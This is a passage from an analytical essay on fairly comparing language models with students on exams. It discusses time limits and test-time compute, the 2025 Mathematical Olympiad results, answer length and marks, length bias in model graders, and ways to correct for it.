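Train-before-test can treat all models alike because they can all be trained on the same examples the same number of times. There is no obvious way to extend this to students, who can't reasonably be asked to do 600,000 mathematics problems. Students also spend a semester getting stuck on exercises and asking tutors for help, which a model can't do. Giving both the same notes would not make up for those months of feedback, and if both had the same amount of time, the model could be trained on the notes thousands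 of times. Nobody knows how many pages of notes or practice questions would match a semester of teaching.

Researchers can still measure how much a particular kind of help raises a model's score. They could test the model first with the exam questions alone, then with a short description of the course and the lecturer's definitions, and finally with the notes and some marked past papers as well. The students had all of this, so none of it would give the model an unfair advantage. If the score rose mostly at the second step, the model had probably lacked information about what the lecturer expected. A rise at the last step would be harder to interpret, because the notes could have taught it the subject and the marked papers could have shown it how to answer.

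A model's score can fall when it is given course material even if the material is useful. Gemma's 22-point loss in Calculus III probably had more to do with how the researchers selected the passages than with the value of the textbook. Before concluding that the material doesn't help, researchers should try more than one way of supplying it and choose between them on an old exam. Trying five ways on the real exam and reporting the best would give the model an advantage that no student had.

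The Illinois results suggest that course notes would have raised Claude 3 Opus's marks at Karlsruhe slightly. A gain of one or two points would have increased its lead over the students from 14.1 points to about 15 or 16. The gain could have been larger in human–computer interaction.

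## What a time limit does to students and to models

The Karlsruhe students worked under a time limit that didn't apply to the models. How much this mattered depends on how many marks students lose by running short of time, and on what running short of time would mean for a program that can write a page in seconds.

### When an exam measures speed

In *Time limits and speed of working in assessments*, a report for the English exams regulator Ofqual, Holmes (2025) calls a test speeded if its scores depend on how fast people work as well as on whether their answers are right. In testing theory, a pure power test has no time limit and measures what people know or can work out, while a pure speed test consists of easy questions and measures how many a person can finish. Real exams mostly fall in between. English school exams, for instance, aren't intended to measure speed, but they need time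 limits because schools have to schedule them, and examiners set those limits largely by precedent and rules of thumb such as "a mark a minute".

An exam should measure speed when working slowly would be a failing. Some medical licensing tests use tight limits because doctors work under similar pressure, and some vocational tests check that a trainee can finish a job in the time an employer would expect. A lecturer who wants to know whether students can prove a theorem has no such reason to limit time. Holmes adds that handwriting speed is relevant only when the test is meant to measure it, so at least that part of the time pressure in a written exam is only an obstacle.

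It is hard to tell from students' scripts whether a time limit was too tight. *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance* (Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2005) describes a guideline that counts a test as unspeeded if virtually everyone answers three quarters of the questions and 80% reach the last one. This misses students who reach the end by rushing. According to Holmes, the problem is worst for long written answers, because a student short of time may plan and write less without leaving any blank space.

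### What extra time is worth

The cleanest way to test the effect of a time limit is to give similar groups the same questions with different limits. Mandinach and colleagues did this in 2001 with the SAT, the American university admission test, randomly assigning students to standard time, time and a half or double time. Because no college would see the results, the researchers offered a prize draw to students who did as well as their earlier scores predicted. They also dropped students who admitted to making little effort, which left 1,929 students.

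Among students without disabilities, the middle ability group gained the most from time and a half, scoring about 43 points higher in mathematics, on a scale from 200 to 800, and about 29 points higher in the verbal part. The weakest group gained nothing in mathematics. The middle and strongest groups averaged slightly lower with double time than with time and a half. Poor pacing may explain this, because the students with double time had to pace themselves through one three-hour block, while the most successful time-and-a-half group had a separate limit for each section.

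Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT* describes a larger experiment with about 100,000 test-takers, in which the researchers shortened a section of the test but kept the time limit the same. Mathematics scores rose again, this time most for the strongest students, who gained almost 35 points. Verbal scores showed no clear trend.

The gains were much smaller on the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline (2003), in *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores*, analysed results from 15,948 people and found that time and a half added about seven points to each score, also on a scale from 200 to 800. Weaker candidates gained slightly more than stronger ones in the quantitative part. This seems to contradict the SAT results, but the weaker GRE candidates may have known enough mathematics to use the extra minutes. Cuff, Keys and colleagues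 (2025), in *Extra time in assessments*, point out that more time can make up for slowness but not for missing knowledge.

Extra time can improve written work too. For ETS's *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, about 300 prospective graduate students each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The 60-minute essays got significantly better marks, and people who called themselves slow writers gained no more than the rest. *Do Time-Constraints Matter?* reports an experiment with multiple-choice exams in which extra time helped men more than women.

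Cuff and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, nearly half of them at university level. Most found that extra time helped at least some students, but the size of the gain varied so much that the reviewers concluded only that it depends on the test and on who takes it. In the studies where no students gained, the standard time limit was usually generous.

Few of these studies used an ordinary course exam. *The Effects of Increased Exam Time on Performance and Test Anxiety* (Marcus, 2022) did, comparing two classes on the same physiology course in San Diego. One class had an hour for a midterm made up mostly of open questions, and the other had two hours for a nearly identical exam. In the published version, the one-hour class averaged 68.1% and the two-hour class 67.1%, a difference well within chance. Yet 85% of the one-hour class said they had wanted more time, although 87% of those who sat the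 exam had attempted the last question. Students' complaints about time are apparently a poor guide to the marks they lost. The two classes came from different terms, though, so this wasn't a randomised experiment.

Marcus also describes a study of a statistics course in which students with unlimited time scored nearly seven percentage points higher than those with 90 minutes. The study had only 26 participants, with an average age of about 41, and Cuff and colleagues note that only the highly anxious students benefited.

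A seven-point gain for the students would have halved Claude 3 Opus's 14.1-point lead at Karlsruhe, while a result like the one in San Diego would have left it unchanged. Neither exam is much like the Karlsruhe ones, but time alone could explain the gap only if the Karlsruhe time limit was unusually tight.

### What a model does with more time

A student with time to spare can check a calculation or try another method. A language model can do something similar by writing more before it answers. It runs its whole network once for every token, so a longer chain of reasoning means more computation on that question. Researchers call this computation test-time compute.

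The extra tokens matter because a single run of the network can do only a limited amount of computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that Transformers, the usual design for language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems in one run. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next run, much as a person does with pencil and paper. Developers now train "reasoning models" to work this way at length, and a researcher can limit how many tokens such a model uses.

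Wang and colleagues tested the effect of shrinking that allowance on 200 problems that tend to draw models into very long reasoning. The problems come from LiveK12Bench, their collection of Chinese high school questions from 2026. The researchers lowered the maximum response length in stages, counting the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. At 3,200 tokens, a tenth of the normal maximum, most models solved only about half as many problems as they did without the restriction. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell earliest and most steeply, while the Qwen3-VL models' accuracy fell least.

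Some of that loss probably came from bad pacing. A student who sees five minutes left writes down the best answer so far, but a model that hits a cap in the middle of its reasoning may return no answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to such timeouts. The same models might lose much less if they were told the limit and planned for it.

Millière and Rathkopf count a tight token limit as an auxiliary factor, and they cite experiments from 2025 in which a larger allowance raised a model's scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. The same argument supports giving a slow but capable student another half hour.

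### Ninety minutes on each side

Suppose a student and a model both sit a 90-minute exam. The student writes 20 words a minute, and the model produces 50 tokens a second, where a token is about three quarters of a word. These are round figures for illustration, and real speeds vary a lot.

A student who wrote for the full 90 minutes would produce 1,800 words, and one who spent half the time reading and thinking would produce 900. In the same 90 minutes, the model could generate 270,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words. Most of those words would be reasoning that nobody marks, so they correspond partly to the student's silent thinking. Still, a model running at a fifth of that speed could write 40,000 words. Limiting the model to 1,800 words at full speed would mean giving it 48 seconds.

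A model can use up 90 minutes if it reasons at great length. LiveK12Bench allows up to 32,000 tokens per question, which would take almost 11 minutes at the assumed speed. A model that used the full allowance on every question, working on one at a time, would finish only eight questions. But Wang and colleagues put the average response at about 4,096 tokens, or 82 seconds. The Karlsruhe exams have about 15 questions each, so a typical reasoning model would finish one in about 20 minutes. If that were too slow, the researchers could send all 15 questions at once to separate copies of the model, which is impossible for a student.

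### Four possible limits

The obvious limit for a model is the time students get, but how much a model can do in that time depends on its hardware. TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry both solve olympiad geometry problems. Peking University reports that TongGeometry took 38 minutes on a consumer machine with one graphics card, while AlphaGeometry took 90 minutes with four graphics cards and nearly eight times as many processor cores. Judged by time alone, TongGeometry would look a little over twice as efficient, but the real difference was much larger. A company could also meet almost any deadline by adding machines.

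A limit on tokens removes the effect of hardware speed, which is why Wang and colleagues use tokens in place of minutes. But models divide text into tokens differently, and a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Some models may not need to write down their reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats its internal processing before choosing a word, and a token count would not include this extra processing. One test sentence was about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of processing, the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks", but after more rounds it ranked "glow sticks" higher.

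A limit on spending accounts for some of what a token limit misses. Running a hundred copies of a model costs about a hundred times as much as running one, however quickly they finish, and larger models usually cost more per token. Cost may be the most useful limit for an employer deciding whether to use the model. It is harder to apply to an exam, because model prices change from month to month and there is no obvious price for the time a student spends on the exam.

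The number of attempts can matter as much as any of these. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

With eight attempts, that is about 83%. The extra attempts help only if something other than the answer key can pick out the right one. In the EPFL study, taking GPT-4's most common answer often failed to do this.

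Students also make several attempts when they cross out a page and start again. An exam could reasonably let the model make any number of attempts before submitting one answer, as long as nobody who knows the solution helps it choose. This rule doesn't limit computation, so researchers would also need to report tokens or cost. It would be better still to report scores at several computation limits, so that readers could see whether the model beats the students only when the limit is very high.

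### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known case in which AI companies kept to the contestants' time limit is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for pre-university students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that its model scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher, according to Scientific American.

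A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had earned 28 points, enough for silver, but they needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for them. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the new system read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. The same limit would have ruled out the 2024 systems, at least on the hardware they used.

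The Gemini system worked on several possible solutions at once and combined them before giving an answer. Luong and Lockhart don't say how many, or how much computation this took. The system may therefore have done far more work in four and a half hours than a single copy of the model could have.

DeepMind says it gave this version of Gemini additional training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general advice on how to approach IMO problems. Contestants also train on old problems and get advice from coaches. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a commentary on the results, argues that the olympiad-specific help was orders of magnitude less than what contestants put in. But contestants can't take solutions into the exam, so if Gemini could consult the collection while it worked, only Gemini had an open-book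 exam.

The olympiad material and special instructions given to Deep Think may not have affected its score. The Decoder reports that DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a Deep Think system without them got the same result. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5%, compared with 83% for Deep Think. Deep Think had extra training as well as more thinking time, so the gap can't be attributed to test-time compute alone.

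OpenAI's announcement of its IMO result, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, describes two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools and no internet. It credits the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and increased test-time compute, not to methods made for the olympiad. Three former medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score. The announcement also uses human solving times to describe how hard the problems are. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, it says top human solvers need about 0.1 minutes for a question in GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem. These times don't show how long the model worked or how many copies of it ran.

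The mathematician Terence Tao responded that AI capability shouldn't be treated as a single quantity, because what a tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help it gets and on how people report the results. He gave the example of the olympiad, where contestants have only pen and paper, can't talk to one another or to their team leader, and can ask the invigilators only to clarify the wording of a question.

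A medal is meaningful because of those conditions. The same six teenagers would surely score more if they could pool their ideas or take a problem home for a week, but nobody would then compare their results with those of a team that followed the rules. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* similarly compares models, which often produce many solutions and submit the one they judge best, to several students who work separately and hand in only the best script.

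The comparison is fair within limits, but copies of one model vary less than several students do, and they share whatever gaps the model has. It also matters who chooses among the drafts. A model that sorts through its own drafts is doing part of what a mathematician does. If the company's staff had picked the best proof, the score would have partly reflected their judgment.

Outsiders could not check most of this. Luong and Lockhart state that the IMO confirmed the answers were complete and correct but did not review the system or the process behind them. *IMO 2025* (2025), an account of that year's olympiad, calls for published test conditions set by an arbiter independent of the AI companies. It also warns against comparing AI results from one year to the next, because the problems change so much. The rise from 28 to 35 points is therefore less informative than the change in conditions,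 from days of computation with human translators to two sessions of four and a half hours without them.

### Efficiency and exam pages in LiveK12Bench

Wang and colleagues tried to build exam conditions into the scoring itself. Their efficiency-weighted score gives each question

S × (1 + 0.15 × ln(4096 / l))

where S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and l is the number of tokens in the response. A right answer of 4,096 tokens earns exactly 1. At half that length it earns about 1.10, and at twice that length about 0.90. A wrong answer earns nothing, however short.

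The model normally receives the text of one question and any accompanying pictures. In a separate setting called exam mode, it receives images of the full exam pages and a question number, and has to find the question and its diagrams by itself, as a student would. The last column below gives exam-mode results for 200 questions with complicated layouts, drawn from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The other two columns are for mathematics only.

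| Model | Accuracy (%) | Efficiency-weighted score | Accuracy in exam mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.3 | 82.9 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2 | 94.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.2 | 84.8 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.9 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0 | 85.2 | 42.9 |

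Weighting accuracy by length changes the models' ranking considerably. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest plain accuracy but ranks eighth of the eleven models with an efficiency score, while Claude Opus 4.6 takes a clear lead. GPT-5 mini overtakes GPT-5. Judging by the scores, a typical correct answer took Claude about 2,300 tokens and Gemini about 6,200.

Claude's overtaking of Gemini hardly depends on the choice of 0.15 as the weight. Gemini's lead in accuracy was only 1.1 points, so any weight above about 0.013 would have put Claude ahead. The ranking depends more on the type of question. On the 200 problems that call for long reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro had the best efficiency-weighted score, at 74.8.

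The cap on response length is more like a student's time limit than this score is, because a model isn't penalized for length until it reaches the cap.

Exam mode also changes the models' ranking, though the evidence for this is weaker. Gemini 3 Pro stays first, Kimi K2.5 moves up to second and Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls well down the list. With 200 questions, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. The size of the overall drop in accuracy, roughly 30 points, is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues compare the exam-mode results with "standard" accuracies that are identical to the models' scores on the whole mathematics set. If they used those scores, some of the drop came from harder questions in other subjects rather than from having to read the page.

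## Whether longer answers earn higher marks

Without a time limit, a model can write far more than a student. Dinh and colleagues believe that this helped the models at Karlsruhe, because the more an answer contains, the more likely it is that something in it is correct. They don't say how many marks this was worth, and they don't compare answer length with marks in their appendices.

The prompt set no limit on length, and some models wrote long answers even when a question said "answer briefly". Some of this text can't have earned marks, because a few models got stuck repeating themselves and others restated the task or explained how one might approach a task of that kind. Five of the seven models still scored below the students, so being free to write long answers wasn't enough by itself. Long answers may have helped Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V more, because they had more correct material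 to add.

### Where the extra marks could come from

A longer answer may earn a higher mark because it contains more relevant content. In the three-point question on Dense Passage Retrieval, an answer with two differences and two advantages probably deserves a higher mark than an answer with one of each. Marks gained this way reflect knowledge, although a student who wrote less may have known just as much and run out of time.

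Someone who isn't sure what the lecturer wants can also use a longer answer to offer several explanations and leave the lecturer to find the right one. The Karlsruhe markers saw something similar on questions that asked whether a statement was true and why. The models often said "true" and then argued for the opposite, which the markers had also seen students do. A lecturer who gives credit for any correct sentence would give such answers some marks.

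Finally, the amount of text may impress the marker, who then gives credit for sentences that add nothing. *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues, 2013) studies one kind of padding in GRE essays called "shell language", meaning stock phrases that would fit almost any essay.

If researchers want to know how well a model knows the subject, only the marks for fuller content should count.

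### Several guesses at one point

Suppose a question is worth one point, and the lecturer awards it if any statement in the answer is correct. Each statement has a 0.3 chance of being correct. An answer with n statements fails only if all of them are wrong, so its chance of earning the point is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

With one statement the chance is 0.30, and with five it is 0.83, although the model knows no more about the subject.

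Now suppose the lecturer also deducts 0.1 for each wrong statement. On average 0.7n of the statements are wrong, so the expected mark is

1 − 0.7ⁿ − 0.07n

| Statements | Chance of the point | Expected mark with deductions | Chance of the point if the model misreads half the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

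With the 0.1 deduction, five statements earn the highest average mark. A sixth would add 0.05 to the chance of earning the point but 0.07 to the expected deductions. A deduction of 0.3 would cancel the average gain from even a second statement. If the mark for a question can't fall below zero, the 0.1 deduction is a weaker deterrent, and five statements earn 0.57 on average instead of 0.48.

These formulas assume that the statements are independent, so that getting one wrong doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. This is doubtful, because a model that misreads the question will probably get every statement wrong. In the last column, the model misreads half the questions and earns nothing on them, however much it writes. On the other half, each statement has a 0.6 chance of being correct. A single statement still earns the point 30% of the time, but adding more statements can never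 raise that above 50%.

Guesses can also fail to be independent in the opposite direction. On a true-or-false question, the two options can't both be wrong, so an answer that defends both always includes the correct one. Most lecturers would not give the point for such an answer, so the value of extra guesses depends heavily on the marking rules.

### Essay length and human markers

Most research on length and marks concerns essays that test how well students write. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw analysed 2,820 essays from the 2005 SAT. The number of words correlated with the score at 0.62 and explained 39% of the variation. A critic named Perelman had claimed that anyone who graded the essays by length alone would be right over 90% of the time. Kobrin and colleagues, who worked for the organisation that runs the SAT, replied that the link was much weaker and that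 developing a point of view takes a certain length. One essay of 220 words got 11 points out of 12, though the average length was 290 words.

The SAT result is typical. Powers (2005), in *Wordiness*, reviewed earlier research, and most of the studies had found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70.

Exams that test knowledge of a subject are more like the Karlsruhe exams. Cambridge Assessment's *How much do I need to write to get top marks* (2018) reports on 5,010 handwritten scripts from an English literature exam for school leavers, who had two hours to write two essays. The correlation between word count and marks was 0.47. The average mark rose with length up to about 1,300 words per essay and then levelled off. Some candidates got the top grade with two essays of just over three pages each, while one filled an 11-page booklet and four extra booklets and got an E, the lowest pass. Cambridge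 Assessment's *How much do I need to write to get top marks?* found that answers of under 500 words could earn top marks in a similar exam for younger students.

None of these correlations shows that markers reward length itself. Students who know more have more to write, so the same pattern would appear even if every marker ignored length.

Markers in the SAT study may have responded to how long an essay looked. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 points and the others 5.3, and a gap of 0.7 points remained after Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for the number of words. Large handwriting or wide spacing can push an essay onto a second page without adding content. The adjustment may also have been too crude to remove the whole effect of word count.

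Some evidence suggests that answer length does not strongly affect marks. A study of more than 5,000 first-year exam results at a Utah law school, described in the ABA Journal, found no statistically significant relationship between typing speed and grades. Students with better undergraduate grades and admission test scores tended to do better, whatever the length of their answers.

### Holding quality constant

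To find out whether markers reward length itself, researchers have to compare long and short answers of equal quality. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tried two ways of doing this in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*

They first looked at 2,389 English essays by school students in Germany and Switzerland, which trained raters had scored. They estimated each student's English from grades, reading and listening tests, and students' ratings of their own writing. These estimates and background factors such as gender and reasoning ability explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding essay length raised the figure to 62%. Length therefore strongly predicted scores even among students with similar estimated English, but the estimates left out much of what makes an essay good. A student with average English and plenty of ideas would write a longer essay and deserve a higher score.

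For their second study, an experiment, they chose 45 of the essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same expert scores, and asked 84 trainee teachers to rate nine each from 0 to 5. The trainees rated the short essays highest, at 3.11 on average, compared with 2.78 for the medium ones and 2.70 for the long ones. The difference was largest for weak essays, which averaged 2.33 when short and 1.49 when long. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that language teachers may concentrate on mistakes, and a longer text usually contains more of them.

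The researchers acknowledge that the experts, whose scores the experiment used as its measure of quality, may have favoured length. If they did, a long essay with a score of 3 was worse than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees were right to rate it lower. The result could therefore mean that the trainees disliked length, that the experts liked it, or both.

Fleckenstein and colleagues also mention a study of primary school writing that helps to show whether markers reward content or padding. Longer texts got much better ratings for content (a correlation of 0.62) but hardly better ones for grammar and spelling (0.09). If length alone had impressed the markers, the ratings for grammar and spelling should have risen too.

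### Human markers and models' answers

Comparing the lengths and marks of students' and models' answers to the same questions would directly test the claim about Karlsruhe. The closest evidence comes from medicine.

In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, assessors rated models' answers to questions about hip replacement. Doubling the number of words multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 16, or by about 10 (plausible range 3.6 to 29.7) after the researchers adjusted for which model wrote the answer. The answers were short, averaging 62 words for GPT-4 and 78 for GPT-4o, so doubling the length could easily add an important fact. The researchers say they can't rule out a halo effect, in which an answer's length makes all of it seem better. GPT-4 got similar accuracy ratings to GPT-4o with about 20% fewer words.

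Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six clinicians to rate answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Some of the answers came from models and some from other clinicians. An answer one standard deviation longer than another had 1.20 times the odds of a higher rating, which is a small effect. Being written by a clinician rather than a model multiplied those odds by 2.65. At those rates, a model's answer would have to be more than five standard deviations longer to make up the difference. Whether a clinician or a model wrote the answer therefore mattered much more than its length, perhaps because the clinicians wrote better answers.

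### Length bias in models as markers

Lecturers marked the Karlsruhe answers, but models now do much of the marking in studies like these. In the EPFL study, GPT-4 marked most of the open answers. If models favour long answers more than people do, studies that use them as markers will overstate how well models would do with a human marker.

Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, tested whether longer answers earn higher marks, using short-answer questions from a German macroeconomics course. Three student assistants and GPT-4 marked the same answers against a sample solution. The markers were not told that another model had written some of the answers. Each question was worth three to five points, and answers over 277 characters, or a few sentences, counted as long.

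| Marker | Short answers (average points) | Long answers (average points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student assistants | 0.94 | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, five answers at a time | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, one answer at a time | 1.07 | 1.97 | 0.90 |

All the markers gave longer answers more points, and much of that was presumably deserved. But GPT-4 added more for length than the assistants did, even after the researchers controlled for the points each assistant had given. When GPT-4 had to rank five answers instead, it no longer favored longer answers more than the assistants did. A marker who awards points can be generous to every long answer, but ranking one answer higher means ranking another lower.

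Telling GPT-4 to ignore length made almost no difference to its length bias. The bias halved when GPT-4 had to check the student's answer for each point in the sample solution and count the points it found. With this method, a student who repeats a point gets credit for it only once.

GPT-4 is an old model, but some newer models also favour length more strongly than people do. In the Rwandan study, five models and the clinicians rated the same answers. The table shows how much the odds of a higher rating rose with each standard deviation of extra length. The last column gives the longer answer's chance of a good rating if an answer of average length has a 50% chance.

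| Marker | Odds multiplied by | Chance for the longer answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53 |
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77 |

All the markers saw the same answers, so differences in their marks can't come from what the answers contained, but may reflect different views of what makes an answer good. Williams and colleagues found that most of the models were too lenient towards irrelevant content but showed no such pattern with missing content. A marker with this bias will nearly always give the longer answer a higher mark.

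Two other studies found little or no excess bias toward longer answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), models rated longer texts higher, but the link effectively disappeared after accounting for human ratings of the same texts, so the models apparently rewarded length about as much as people did. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and the model marker's score. GPT-5 wrote two to four times as much as the smaller models in that study but got no higher scores for it. However, in *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, the models' preference for longer responses was stronger than people's, at 17.3% against 12.9%.

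The bias seems to depend on the marker and the task, so researchers who use a model to mark exams should measure it for their own case. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a simple way to do this with pairs of answers, one better than the other:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A marker that chooses correctly in 80% of the first kind of pair and 60% of the second has a bias of 20 percentage points. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses a harder test, which pairs a bare correct answer with a long, well-organised argument for a wrong one.

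A marker can also favour detail rather than length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested model markers on pairs of answers to questions about images. The markers chose correctly more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the pairs, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in 50%. In an exam, such a marker would do well as long as detailed answers were usually right, but would give far too much credit to an answer that was confident, detailed and wrong.

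### Estimating a score at equal length

Another approach is to correct the scores after marking for the marker's preference for long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a fixed baseline model's answers. The model's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it is expected to win.

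They fitted the following equation to the results:

P = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψγ)

P is the probability that the marker prefers the model's answer. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. θ is how much better the model is than the baseline in general, and ψγ adjusts for the difficulty of the particular request. The middle term is the effect of length, where d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the choice. The tanh function flattens out, so going from twice to three times the baseline's length matters less than going from equal length to twice.

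To estimate the result at equal length, the researchers set d to zero, which removes the middle term, the one for length. Suppose that for some request the length term is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to −0.4. The marker would then prefer the model's answer 55% of the time, but only 40% if both answers were equally long.

Dubois and colleagues checked the method by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo with its ordinary prompt.

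| Model | Win rate, concise (%) | Win rate, detailed (%) | Corrected, concise (%) | Corrected, detailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

A single instruction about length nearly tripled GPT-4 Turbo's win rate. Correcting for length reduced the range of its win rates from 41 points to 10 and removed almost all of the variation in Mixtral's. It also raised the correlation with the model ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Claude 3 Opus wrote shorter answers than the baseline, and the correction raised its win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%.

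The correction can be manipulated. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the best ones whole, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the equation treated the bad results as an effect of the answers' short length. An adjustment that limits φ lowered the win rate to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

Researchers could apply the same idea to exam marks, with one term for whether a student or a model wrote the answer and another for its length. However, the students' and models' answers would need to overlap in length. If every model's answer were longer than every student's, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in marks came from the length or the author. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a similar objection to AlpacaEval, which doesn't check whether each model has produced both short and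 long answers. The paper suggests prompting the models for whichever kind is missing.

A correction for length also removes marks that an answer earned for its content. If a model's answer is longer because it covers two more correct points, the correction attributes the marks for those points to length and subtracts them. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. On an exam, that assumption is reasonable when the extra length is padding, but not when it is content.

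### Word limits and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit how much the model can write. Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest a strict character limit for students' answers, because GPT-4's bias was strongest among the longer ones. A model whose final answer is limited can still reason at length beforehand, so the limit doesn't address the difference in time.

Researchers with access to the students' scripts could use the longest student answer to each question as the limit. Without the scripts, they could estimate how much a student can write. The school leavers in the Cambridge literature exam wrote just over 1,000 words an hour, which would leave about 130 words for each answer in a two-hour exam with 15 questions. This would be a worse limit, because students don't write continuously in a computer science exam and a proof needs more room than a definition.

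The main objection to a word limit is that it may penalize answers that are long because they are complete. A model that covers every case in a proof shouldn't lose marks because it needed 150 words and the limit was 130. This is less of a problem if the limit is the length of the longest student answer, because at least one student wrote that much. Researchers can also check where extra length stops raising marks. In the Cambridge exam, a limit of 1,300 words per essay would have lowered the average candidate's mark very little.

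Asking for short answers is gentler, and the Tübingen researchers did this in their prompt. It works only if the model complies, and some of the Karlsruhe models did not. When asked to be brief, a model may also leave out something the lecturer wanted, as a student might, so the request should match what the students were told.

Marking only the first answer prevents a model from gaining marks through extra guesses. This rule suits questions that ask for one fact or a fixed number of reasons. If a question asks for three reasons, for example, the lecturer can stop reading after the third. The rule doesn't suit a proof or a discussion, which has no separate answers to choose from. Lecturers would also need to let students cross out a first attempt, since a reasoning model can discard its own before writing the answer that the lecturer sees.

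Penalties for errors discourage guessing without restricting complete answers. Some exams already have mild penalties of this kind. According to Cambridge International's *In the Writing paper how important is it for candidates*, candidates who go far beyond the recommended length in one of its language exams aren't penalised for length itself. But irrelevant material can lower the mark for completing the task, worth 10 of the 28 points, and extra sentences create more chances for mistakes, which can lower the mark for accuracy. Examiners have to announce such rules in advance. Deducting points from the Karlsruhe models now would penalise guesses that carried no penalty when the exam was taken, and the student average would still be based on the old rules.

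An experiment could show which of these remedies an exam needs. Kobrin and colleagues proposed writing SAT essays that share a topic and examples and differ only in length. For a model's exam answers, researchers could prepare one version without the padding and another that also drops every guess after the first. Different lecturers would then mark the original and the two shorter versions. Any marks lost by removing the padding would have come from length, and any further marks lost would have come from the extra guesses. Dinh and colleagues have published the models' 1,120 answers with the lecturers' marks, so the experiment could start with those answers.

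## Who marks the answers and which students are compared

The lecturers at Karlsruhe knew they were marking models' answers. The student averages came from the original marking of each exam, perhaps by other people. A strict marker does little harm to the comparison if the same person marks both sets of answers, because both scores fall, but if different people mark them, part of the gap may come from the markers.

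### One paper among two hundred

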